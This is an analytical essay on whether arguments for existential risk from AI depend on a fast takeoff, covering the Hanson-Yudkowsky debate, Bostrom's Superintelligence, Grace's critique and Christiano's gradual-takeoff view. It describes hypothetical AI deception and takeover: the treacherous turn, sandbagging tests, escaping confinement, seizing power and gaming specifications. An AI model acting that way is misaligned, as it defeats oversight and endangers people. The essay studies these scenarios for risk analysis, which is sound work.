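# The role of takeoff speed in arguments for existential risk from AI since 2014

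## What takeoff means and how to tell whether an argument depends on it

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, "takeoff" means the transition from AI roughly as capable as a human to AI far more capable than any human. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these risks to a wide audience, expected this transition to be fast once it began, with AI doing much of the work of improving AI. Some readers thought the whole case for existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) depended on that expectation. If so, anyone who comes to expect a slow takeoff can mostly stop worrying. Others who share the worry think the case never depended on speed. To settle the disagreement, we have to examine the main arguments one at a time, because different writers have relied on speed to different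 degrees, and some have relied on it heavily without quite saying so.

People define takeoff and its speeds in different ways. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum where much of this dispute has taken place, says takeoff ends when a system is capable enough to control the fate of civilisation, and that a "soft" takeoff lasts years or decades. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, set out to compile the definitions in circulation because people would argue to him for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff and, when he pressed them for specifics, turn out to mean something quite different from what he had assumed.

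### The bare argument, and where speed gets in

With the details stripped away, the case for existential risk from AI comes to about five steps:

1. People build AI systems that can plan and act, and that beat humans at the things that bring power, such as science, hacking, persuasion and strategy.
2. At least some of these systems have goals that differ from what their makers wanted.
3. Such a system gains by taking power, since money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal.
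4. It succeeds, alone or together with others like it.
5. Humans never get the power back.

None of these steps specifies a timescale, so they could lead to a takeover in fifty years or in a weekend. Speed matters because people will presumably try to address steps 2 and 4, and a fast takeoff gives them less opportunity to do so.

One thing they need is time to notice. A warning shot is visible misbehaviour by an AI too weak to do lasting harm: it lies to its operators, say, or copies itself onto a machine it has no business on, and someone catches it. If five years separate the first warning shots from the first system that could win a fight with humanity, governments and laboratories have five years in which to take fright. If three weeks separate them, hardly anyone outside the laboratory will have heard. (A slow takeoff doesn't guarantee warning shots, though. A system clever enough to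 know what its operators are looking for may simply behave until it no longer has to.)

Fixing a problem probably takes longer than noticing it. It is much easier to see that a system lies than to work out how to build one that doesn't, and a patch that stops the detectable lies may leave the rest. In a slow takeoff, researchers can repeatedly try a method on one generation of systems and see it fail on the next. Whether that is enough depends on how hard the problem is and whether competing firms wait for a solution. Takeoff speed doesn't determine either of these.

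Takeoff speed also affects whether one system gets far ahead of all the others. If two laboratories are three months apart and capability doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by about 19 per cent. If capability doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of eight. A large enough gap may give the leader what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it dominate the world. A rapid takeoff therefore makes step 4 easier for a lone system, provided it acts before its rival catches up. But step 4 doesn't strictly require a lone system. If most of the powerful AIs in the world have goals their makers never intended, and between them they run most of the economy, humans could lose control even if no single system dominates.

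Step 5 refers to the "first critical try", a common phrase in this literature for the first time anyone builds or runs an AI able to take over the world, when nobody could correct a failure. There is a first critical try at any takeoff speed, but the speed affects how much practice people have had, just beforehand, on systems nearly as strong.

### Five things people call a fast takeoff

A good deal of confusion comes from treating "fast takeoff" as one claim when it usually bundles several. The sorting below follows Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*:

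- A *fast* takeoff takes little calendar time. Authors differ on how little, so any number belongs to the author who gave it.
- A *discontinuous* takeoff goes much faster than past trends would have predicted.
- A *concentrated* takeoff leaves one actor or system far ahead of everyone else.
- An *intelligence explosion* is explosive growth in AI capability that comes from AI contributing to AI research, whether one system does the contributing or a great many do.
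- *Recursive self-improvement* is one system improving itself, then using the improved ability to do so again.

A takeoff can easily be fast without being discontinuous, putting one developer far ahead, or involving an intelligence explosion. If AI capability, on some measure everybody accepts, has doubled every four months for a decade and continues to do so, and "far more capable than humans" is six doublings beyond human level, the takeoff lasts two years. Most people would call that fast, but it isn't discontinuous, because extrapolating the trend would have predicted it. If a dozen firms buy the same chips and read the same papers, none of them gets far ahead. And if the doublings come from bigger computers and more human engineers, there is no intelligence explosion.

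A takeoff could be discontinuous and, by many standards, slow, if the trends pointed to one lasting a century and it lasted fifteen years. It could also be concentrated and slow, if for instance one state controlled the supply of advanced chips and pulled steadily ahead of the others over two decades.

The two feedback terms are the ones people run together most. Thousands of AI researchers, copies of several different models, could be designing the next generation at several laboratories at once. That might well produce an intelligence explosion, though no system in the story ever improves itself. Going the other way, a system could improve itself and get nowhere much. Say its first round of changes makes it 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, halving each time. However many rounds it runs, it ends up about 21 per cent better than it started. Feedback explodes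 only if the returns hold up, and someone has to argue for that. (Many authors use "recursive self-improvement" loosely, for AI helping to build better AI anywhere in the industry, so it pays to check which of the two a given author has in mind.)

### From Good to foom

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it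 under control".

Good didn't say how long the intelligence explosion would take, or claim that one project would pull far ahead of the others. He described machines designing other machines, which is an intelligence explosion but not necessarily recursive self-improvement. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he wasn't arguing for caution. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the later, darker reading through the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay drew heavily on Good and raised the possibility of human extinction, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky's default scenario was a self-modifying AI that rapidly becomes superintelligent and has, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power.

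In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and includes a live debate the two held in 2011. Their debate popularized "foom" as a nickname for a very fast takeoff by a single self-improving system.

Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from the observation that whatever has done the designing on Earth has so far mostly not redesigned itself. Evolution built cats, but cats did not rebuild evolution. Science builds on earlier science, but scientists have the same brains the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking would have no such fixed part. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the difference with a bond. If you spend the interest, your total payout grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If you reinvest it, growth is proportional to what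 you already have, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the result is exponential, *y* = *e*^(*mt*). Yudkowsky argued that a whole chain of such processes feeding back into itself should either fizzle or "go foom" (improve explosively), because growth at a pace comfortable for humans would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

The equation alone doesn't imply a hard takeoff because, as a commenter under the post pointed out, *m* can be anything. At 5 per cent a year the doubling time is about fourteen years; at 500 per cent a year it is about seven weeks. Yudkowsky did not claim to predict the curve quantitatively, so his argument depends on his view of the returns, for which his main evidence was the short evolutionary distance from chimpanzees to people. *Hard Takeoff* also lists ways other than self-improvement for a jump to happen. A slowly improving AI might seize thousands of times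 more computing power over the internet, or people might already own far more computing power than they know how to use for thinking, so that one good idea about software would put it all to use at once.

Hanson thought the returns argument was wrong about how innovation works. In an economy, he said, dozens of factors constantly speed each other up, and the result is usually still ordinary exponential growth. His favourite example was Doug Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team on that plan and in 1968 showed an astonished audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights accumulated across a large community, which a small, isolated team doesn't have. Yudkowsky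 replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because better tools did little to improve the brains using them.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about how concentrated power would become. When they debated again in 2011, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it, describing "a brain in a box in a basement" that outruns everyone. Hanson argued against it because the first movers' share had been shrinking. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but farming spread about half by farmers taking land and half by neighbours copying them, and Edinburgh had a head start in industry but did not come to dominate the world.

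Hanson and Yudkowsky were much closer on speed than the usual summary suggests. Hanson was extrapolating from past jumps in economic growth, and Yudkowsky summed up the resulting forecast as an economy that doubles every month, which would make it about four thousand times larger in a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Hanson as expecting gradual progress, with many inventors building on each other's work over decades or centuries. The post is right about the many inventors but leaves out the forecast of rapid growth. Hanson could foresee a takeoff that was fast, in line with a very long trend, and shared among many inventors.

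The most relevant part of the 2008 debate is a short exchange near the end about whether Yudkowsky's argument needed a very fast takeoff. Hanson had been attacking the idea that an AI might go from unimportant to world-beating in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that a foom lasting two years would support his argument just as well. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a *local* foom, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. When pressed, he gave up the speed but kept the assumption that the takeoff would happen within a single project.

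### The removal test

Yudkowsky's concession on speed suggests a general method, which can be called the removal test. It consists of removing the premise of a fast takeoff from an argument and seeing whether the conclusion still follows, and with how much confidence. A strict test assumes that takeoff is slow, because an argument that never mentions speed can still depend on it. "Fast takeoff" covers five things, so the test has to be run on each one the author uses. In the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky's argument still holds without the one-week timescale, by his own account, but without the secret lead it has no answer to Hanson's objection.

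The premise is *dropped* if the argument doesn't use it, *demoted* if it raises the risk but the conclusion holds without it, and *kept* if the conclusion doesn't hold without it.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each row represents an imaginary author, and the conclusion used in the last column is that the risk of catastrophe is serious, say 10 per cent or more.

| Author | Chance of a fast takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Overall risk | Verdict on "serious risk" |
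| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 50% | 48% | 50% | dropped |
| B | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% | demoted |
| C | 80% | 70% | 1% | 56% | kept |
| D | 95% | 97% | 30% | 94% | demoted |

Author A is nearly sure that takeoff will be fast, but A's estimate of existential risk would barely change if A came to expect the slowest takeoff imaginable. Quoting an author's forecast shows only that the author believes in a fast takeoff, not that the author's argument relies on one.

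Hanson thinks a local intelligence explosion is unlikely, but he still treats it as the premise that would justify general worry about AI risk now. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he wrote that if such an explosion might come soon, it could make more sense for people in general, not just those directly involved, to worry today about keeping control of rogue AI.

Author D is probably the most common case in real disputes. D's argument gives a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe, which falls to 30 per cent without a fast takeoff. A 30 per cent chance is still appalling and would justify most of what people worried about AI want done. D therefore needs a fast takeoff to conclude that we are almost certainly doomed, but it only adds support to the conclusion that the risk is serious. Two people can argue at length about whether "the AI risk argument" needs a fast takeoff and both be right,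 because each has a different conclusion in mind. A verdict on whether an argument depends on fast takeoff has to name the conclusion it is about.

Real authors rarely publish both of the middle columns. The best evidence is usually how they respond to someone who expects a slow takeoff. They may argue that things would still end badly, or they may return to arguing that takeoff won't be slow.

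## Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014): a fast or moderate takeoff as the expected course

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, treated takeoff speed and concentration as separate questions, as Yudkowsky had done when Hanson pressed him. He gave each a chapter, and much of the rest of the book builds on his answers. He also separated both from the question of when human-level AI will arrive, since someone could expect machines to take a very long time to reach human level and then surpass it quickly.

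In Bostrom's account, a takeoff starts at the "human baseline", the ability of a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country, fixed at its 2014 level. It ends at "strong superintelligence", an ability vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. Along the way the system may pass the "crossover", after which most of its further improvement comes from its own work rather than from work others do on it.

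Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last and what people could do during them. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which would give people time to train experts, try one method after another and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, long enough to apply existing institutions to the problem but too short to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, in which case "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

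These ranges don't match current usage. Most people now would call a three-year takeoff fast, and Bostrom calls it moderate. His forecast of a "fast or medium" takeoff therefore covers everything from an afternoon to several years, and the only thing it counts as unlikely is a transition lasting decades. (The boundaries also move a little. In the chapter on concentration, "fast" stretches to weeks and "slow" starts at "many years".)

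Bostrom knew that predicting a fast or moderate takeoff would sound strange. The nearest parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took at least decades, so the historical base rate for anything faster is zero. He also chose not to rely on Hanson's extrapolation from past jumps in growth, in which the world economy would double about every two weeks. His forecast therefore depends on an argument about how hard it is to make a mind smarter.

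### Why improvement might get easier at human level

The argument starts from a schematic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so if it doubles, the same effort produces half the progress. Until someone says how to measure optimization power, recalcitrance and the rate of improvement, the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing. It helps by separating the question of takeoff speed into how effort and difficulty each change around the time a machine reaches human level.

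Bostrom thinks recalcitrance is high for ways of raising intelligence that don't involve machines. Better diet mostly helps the malnourished, and a vast amount of work on making organisations more efficient yields perhaps a couple of per cent a year. He thinks recalcitrance may be lower for machines, for three main reasons.

Bostrom first considers algorithms. If one missing idea has held up human-level AI while everything else was ready, a system may jump from below human level to far above it once someone finds that idea. Progress could also be hidden. Suppose a system has a specialised part and a general reasoning part, and always uses whichever gives the better answer. The general part can improve for years without any visible effect, but once it overtakes the specialised part, the whole system starts improving at the general part's pace. People may also misjudge the distances between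 levels of intelligence. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's picture of a scale on which a village idiot and Einstein are very close together, so that an AI which had seemed merely dumb for decades could cross the gap between them in a month.

The second reason is content, meaning what the system knows rather than how it thinks. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer, and masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. The third reason is hardware, since once the software works, its owners can buy more computers and run more copies or faster ones. A program that started on a single PC could get thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars, and custom chips might add another factor of ten or a hundred. Bostrom uses the word "overhang" for resources like these, which already exist when the first human-level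 system arrives and which it can suddenly use.

Bostrom also expects effort to rise, because a project that reaches human level will attract money and researchers, and past the crossover the system's own growing ability becomes the main source of effort. Combining the two halves of his argument, he concludes that a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely, though he can't rule out a slow one. He gives no probability for either judgement.

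### What feedback settles

The argument seems strongest at the crossover, since recursive self-improvement sounds as if it must lead to an explosion. In the table's worked example, the system's intelligence, *I*, starts at 1, and the takeoff ends when *I* reaches 1,000. The system supplies all the effort, so optimization power equals *I*. The time constant is one year, so the system initially improves at a rate that would double its intelligence in a year. The feedback is the same in every row, and only the behaviour of recalcitrance, *R*, differs.

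| Recalcitrance as *I* grows | Growth | Solution | Time to reach 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| falls as 1/*I* | d*I*/d*t* = *I*² | *I* = 1/(1 − *t*) | just under 1 year |
| stays constant | d*I*/d*t* = *I* | *I* = *e*^*t* | about 6.9 years |
| rises as √*I* | d*I*/d*t* = √*I* | *I* = (1 + *t*/2)² | about 61 years |
| rises as *I* | d*I*/d*t* = 1 | *I* = 1 + *t* | 999 years |

In the top row the last doubling, from 500 to 1,000, takes about nine hours. In the bottom row it takes five hundred years. Each row describes recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, so feedback alone doesn't tell us whether to expect an explosion or a millennium of slow gains. The speed also depends on the time constant. If it were a day instead of a year, even the growth in the bottom row would take less than three years, and Bostrom thinks doubling times of seconds are possible in some scenarios.

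Yudkowsky came to frame the issue in much the same way. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he identified the crucial quantity as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to build better minds. Recent work inspired by growth economics also finds that the outcome depends on returns of this kind. In one model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI's research efficiency can grow hyperbolically, approaching infinity in a finite time, if a single exponent is above one.

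Bostrom included a box of mathematics of his own. In its main example, outside researchers supply a constant effort *c*, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, which he took to be roughly the historical rate for chips and software combined. Constant effort can only produce steady doubling if recalcitrance is falling as 1/*I*, and Bostrom supposes that it goes on falling that way. At the crossover the system contributes as much as the outsiders do. From then on

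d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*

and the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capacity heads for infinity at month 18. Bostrom says it has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months, although by his equation that happens at 17.97 months, and at 17.9 the system is only about 260 times as capable as it was at the crossover. In the two days between, it nearly quadruples. Without the system's own contribution, a thousandfold gain would have taken about fifteen years.

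The explosion in this example depends on assuming that outside effort had been constant. If effort had been growing in step with capacity, the same record of 18-month doublings would mean that recalcitrance was constant, and growth after the crossover would be exponential. If effort had been growing faster than capacity, recalcitrance would have been rising, and the case would belong in the lower half of the table. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that investment and staff in the chip industry had also been rising, so Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power per dollar) overstates progress per unit of effort. He suggests that software gains may make up the difference, but he doesn't show that they do.

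Bostrom presents the box as an illustration and concludes from it only that feedback tends to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. This holds even in the bottom row, where growth would slow under constant outside effort alone but stays steady because the system contributes to its own improvement. But a takeoff sped up by feedback could still last 999 years. Bostrom's expectation of a fast or moderate takeoff therefore also depends on his claims about recalcitrance, which his critics attacked.

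### Grace's ten steps and Hanson's review

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for the weekly online reading group she ran on the book, rewrote the chapter as an explicit argument and filled in assumptions that it seemed to use without stating them. Her version runs roughly as follows:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
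3. Optimization power will increase after that point.
4. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance will stay similarly high for a while before the crossover.
5. A high ratio before the crossover will produce explosive growth, or else the crossover is close.
6. So human-level AI will reach the crossover within minutes to years.
7. After the crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster, in line with the AI's own capacity.
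8. Recalcitrance won't grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.
9. So AI at the crossover will reach superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. So human-level AI will probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace doubted that the argument holds, and she thought step 5 the most controversial. Steps 2 to 4 imply that the ratio is higher than it used to be, but they don't establish how high, and plenty of technologies have attracted more money and become easier to work on without progressing explosively. The alternative in step 5, that the crossover is close by, needs separate support. If a system supplies 1 per cent of the effort going into its own improvement, doubling its ability raises the total by 1 per cent, which is too little to notice.

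Grace makes the same point with Google. Suppose its engineers make search 10 per cent faster, and its own staff spend half a per cent of their working time searching. The company then saves 0.05 per cent of its working time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as quickly. For the loop to matter, Google's products would have to help with nearly everything its employees do. (An AI that can do research is a better candidate than a search engine, since research is what goes into making AI. That makes a nearby crossover more plausible than the Google case suggests, but it doesn't fix where the crossover is.)

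She also looked for evidence on step 3, or at least on the idea that more effort produces more progress. She compared funding for renewable energy, which rose sharply around 1980 after the oil crisis, with various measures of the technologies' performance. There was surprisingly little relationship, and some of the performance curves were almost straight. This is one example, as she said, but it is a reason not to assume that a surge in funding will quickly improve results.

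Commenters on her post objected to step 2. Bostrom's fast reader becomes superintelligent by reading the internet, but a machine that could read that fast would presumably have read most of the internet on the way to human level. Similarly, if extra computers are cheap and useful, the project will have bought them earlier to make up for poor software. On this view, the overhangs are large only if AI first appears at human level, having used none of them.

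Events have favoured the objection about content, since developers train language models on a large part of the public web while the models are still well short of general human ability. The objection is less clearly right about hardware. Bostrom allowed that the first human-level system might come from a big project running on expensive supercomputers, which its owners couldn't cheaply scale up. But if creating such a system takes much more computing than running it, its makers can run a great many copies as soon as it is finished, so the overhang remains even if they spent heavily to create the system.

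The missing-insight argument fared worse. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it grossly implausible that superhuman intelligence is only one idea away, because human intelligence has many facets and AI research had advanced steadily for sixty years. A commenter in Grace's reading group adds that anyone could claim an unfinished project is just one insight from completion. Such final insights are possible, but they seem rare in large projects, and Bostrom gives no special reason to expect one in AI.

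Hanson reviewed the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and objected, as in 2008, more to its claims about concentration than to those about speed. He couldn't see how a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could become better at innovation than everyone else combined, when everyone else was already trying as hard as they could. He argued that feedback from better software would help outsiders nearly as much as insiders, since they would buy and sell the same tools. A project that shut itself off to keep its discoveries secret would also lose the revenue from selling them.

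Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. He compares this to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal, and who might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. He also draws on his nine years as an AI researcher, during which he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

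He described the book's premise as a project growing from almost nothing to world domination "within a few weeks". Bostrom's claim is broader, since a moderate takeoff can last years. The objection still applies, though, because Bostrom's argument for a single dominant project needs an explanation of why the rest of the world doesn't keep up.

### How long a lead has to be

In chapter 5, Bostrom asks whether the leading project will gain a decisive strategic advantage. A project that used this advantage to suppress its rivals would create what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a tyranny, a democracy or an AI.

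Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the leader's head start. To estimate head starts, he looks at six technologies over which the superpowers competed. The leader was ahead of the nearest follower by roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for the first satellite, 1 for putting a human in space, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. If a takeoff lasts days, the first project will have finished before the second starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will almost certainly go through it at the same time. Bostrom thinks a moderate takeoff could easily go either way.

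Bostrom then shows how a lead can become decisive in a takeoff that isn't fast. Suppose it takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the second project is six months behind. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. The lead is decisive because it is longer than the three-month final stretch. The total length of the takeoff doesn't matter, so twenty years of gradual progress followed by the same three months would have the same result.

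Even a lead shorter than the final stretch can be enough if growth is accelerating. If a rival in the worked example is four months behind, as with satellites and intercontinental missiles, its position when the leader reaches 1,000 depends on recalcitrance. The rival is at about 3 if recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, at about 717 if it is constant, and at 999.7, almost level with the leader, if it rises in proportion to *I*.

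Under the removal test, this step fairly clearly needs a premise about takeoff speed, but a narrower one than "takeoff will be fast". The last part of the takeoff must be quick compared with the gap between competitors. If takeoff were slow throughout, with no fast final stage, Bostrom would lose his main route to a decisive strategic advantage. He more or less says so when he calls parallel takeoffs highly likely in the slow case.

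Bostrom gives some reasons to expect a widening gap between the leader and its followers that don't depend on takeoff speed. Followers who fall too far behind may be unable to use what the leader discovers. An AI whose parts all share one goal has no disgruntled employees for rivals to bribe or poach, so its secrets may leak more slowly than a company's, though he notes that software is easy to steal because a thief could carry it out on a memory stick. The leader's advantages might concentrate power even in a slow takeoff, but Bostrom doesn't argue that they would be enough on their own.

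An actor with a decisive advantage also might not use it. The United States may have had one, or been able to get one, while it was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't conquer the world. Bostrom lists what might have restrained a human government: diminishing returns to more territory, moral rules, doubts about whether the plan would work, fear of being overthrown by some of the conspirators, and the cost. He thinks most of these would restrain an AI less. This part of his argument doesn't depend on takeoff speed, but it applies only once someone has the advantage.

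### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that testing an AI in a sealed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well would not show that it is safe. A friendly AI would behave well under test, but so would a sufficiently clever unfriendly one, because it gains by being released. The unfriendly AI would cooperate while it is weak, and more convincingly as it gets smarter, then strike without warning once it is strong enough that human opposition no longer matters. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The AI might also hide how capable it is, for example by deliberately failing some of the harder tests.

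The deception Bostrom describes does not require a fast takeoff. His illustrative story begins with years and decades of gradual progress. Driverless trucks crash, a military drone kills civilians, and each time the remedy is a smarter system that makes fewer mistakes. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, which holds until a system is clever enough to pretend to be safe. In this story a long run-up increases the danger, because the growing record of improvement falsely reassures people.

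But the step from hidden hostility to catastrophe depends on the pace of takeoff. A slow takeoff leaves more time for warning shots from AIs that have bad goals but aren't yet good at concealing them. An AI that does conceal its goals must also wait until nobody can stop it, and that moment may never come if several AIs have comparable abilities. Bostrom's definition of the treacherous turn, in which the AI "strikes, forms a singleton", assumes that the AI has a decisive strategic advantage.

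A slow takeoff helps less against a second version of the treacherous turn. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by giving good answers and making money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's pleasure centres would work better. Its earlier behaviour was honest but no guide to what it would do next. People could learn something from watching weaker systems hit on similar ideas, provided those systems didn't know enough to hide them. Overall, the treacherous turn has a reduced role in the argument. It explains why slow progress might fail to protect us, and fast progress makes it much more dangerous.

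### The takeover scenario

Chapter 6 contains the story that many readers remember, in which researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence, at first with a lot of help. It becomes better at AI design than they are, then rapidly improves itself again and again. It plans in secret, acts docile, and if necessary talks or hacks its way out of confinement. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps by releasing a weapon everywhere at once, or just by covering the Earth with its own construction projects over a few days or weeks.

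A slow takeoff would undermine more of Bostrom's takeover scenario than just its second phase. He assumes a world where the superintelligence "has as yet no peers", and its powers, such as hacking, strategy and persuasion, are defined relative to everyone else's. As Grace explains in *Superintelligence 8*, he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do with its combined resources. An AI that would be an unstoppable hacker against the computer security of 2014 may have no special advantage in a world that has spent twenty years getting used to AIs nearly as good and using them as defenders. The scenario therefore still depends on a fast takeoff that concentrates power in one AI. Bostrom offers it as an illustration and warns against fixating on the details, so losing it would weaken his argument less than losing chapter 5 would.

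Bostrom infers that great intelligence would bring great power because a small increase in brain size made humans dominant. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace quotes, objected that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Perhaps a superintelligence would be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. If so, even a takeoff that finished within hours could leave the AI unable to conquer anything.

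### What is left if takeoff is slow

In chapter 8, Bostrom argues from three claims that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage and so be able to shape the future by itself. Its final goals could be almost anything, because high intelligence doesn't bring human values with it (he calls this the orthogonality thesis). And nearly any final goal gives it reason to gather resources and remove threats (instrumental convergence), which endangers people because they are made of useful atoms and might get in the way.

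Bostrom's claim about decisive advantage depends on takeoff speed, while his claims about goals and resources do not. Readers' formal reconstructions of his argument put the claim about decisive advantage near the centre. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes it the second premise of his main argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from a university seminar, goes further and states the whole thesis as a claim about what follows from a superintelligence *explosion*.

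The same chapter contains an early version of the idea of a first critical try. Bostrom calls a failure "malignant" if it brings existential catastrophe, and observes that there will be at most one such failure. In *Superintelligence 12*, Grace summarizes this as not getting a second try. This establishes how severe a failure would be, but not how likely one is.

Chapter 11 discusses "multipolar" outcomes, in which no single system dominates. Bostrom finds them unattractive, but he doesn't say that everybody dies. He thinks that if property rights hold, humans' total wealth could rise even if nobody has solved the problem of controlling AI, because the economy would grow so quickly that even a shrinking share of it might be worth more over time. In the longer run, population growth could push people back to subsistence incomes. If machines found ways around property rights, people could suddenly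 lose what they owned. A singleton might still form, either through a treaty among the AIs or because organisations made up of copies with the same goals can grow without the infighting that limits human ones.

Bostrom's multipolar scenario isn't quite a slow takeoff, since much of the chapter concerns a world after the transition, in which populations of digital workers can double in minutes. He shows that having many AIs wouldn't make us safe, but says much less about the effect of many AIs combined with thirty years to adjust. He ends by remarking that the original control problem remains unsolved in a multipolar world, then returns to how to keep a single superintelligence safe. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor (2014) got the impression that Bostrom doubted much could be done about the multipolar risks, found this strange, and wanted to know how humans might bargain for a habitable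 niche.

How much Bostrom's argument needs a fast takeoff therefore depends on which conclusion he is defending. The claim that catastrophe is the plausible default does need one, but only in the narrow sense that the final stretch is short compared with the leading project's lead over its rivals. Without that premise, he describes a future in which people may end up poor, sidelined or expropriated, but gives no argument that we should expect it. The more modest claim, that superintelligence is an existential risk worth preparing for long in advance, depends less on takeoff speed. AIs with the wrong goals would still be dangerous if they arrived gradually and in numbers, though Bostrom clearly thought gradual arrival would help. In his description of a slow takeoff, most of the preparations people made beforehand become obsolete as better solutions come into view.

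## Christiano (2018–2021): gradual takeoff, and catastrophe without an explosion

Bostrom said little about how a gradual takeoff involving many AIs could lead to catastrophe. Within about a year of his book, others who shared his worry were trying to make the case for it without an intelligence explosion. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), Viktoriya Krakovna, a machine learning researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that sceptics kept dismissing the explosion as science fiction and concluding that there was little to worry about. She thought an explosion "relatively likely". But she effectively applied the removal test to her own view, saying she would expect general AI to pose an existential risk even if she knew for certain that an explosion was impossible.

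Her reasons were mostly about goals and incentives. Companies and governments want AI that is as powerful as possible, and physical limits on intelligence probably lie well above the human level. An AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources. Systems also do what people ask for rather than what people want. For example, a genetic algorithm meant to design an oscillator instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. Writing human values into code is hard, and a system that understood those values perfectly might still not adopt them. An AI with internet access could also copy itself onto thousands of machines.

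None of this mentions speed, so Krakovna had to answer the objection that without an explosion people would have time to stay in control. She replied that governments and universities react slowly and might not keep up with an AI that reached human or superhuman level "over months or even years", which is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's ranges. Her argument dropped the explosion but still involved a fairly fast takeoff, and she didn't discuss one lasting thirty years. AlexMennen (2017) separated the same two claims on LessWrong in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*. The fullest account of how things could go wrong gradually came from Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

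### How slow a slow takeoff is

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval.

An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19 per cent a year (2^(1/4) − 1), and one that doubles in a year grows 100 per cent. World output currently grows roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. The "slow" path therefore requires the world economy to grow about six times as fast as it does now for four years, before growth speeds up further.

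Christiano expected growth to accelerate continuously along a roughly hyperbolic curve. In the simplest such curve, output is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date when the formula goes to infinity, and output doubles each time the remaining time halves. Eight years before *T*, the economy is growing at 12.5 per cent a year. The next four doublings take four years, two years, one year and six months. A real economy would hit some limit before *T*. Christiano's definition counts this path as slow, and Bostrom would probably have called it moderate. In this report's terms, it is a fast but continuous takeoff.

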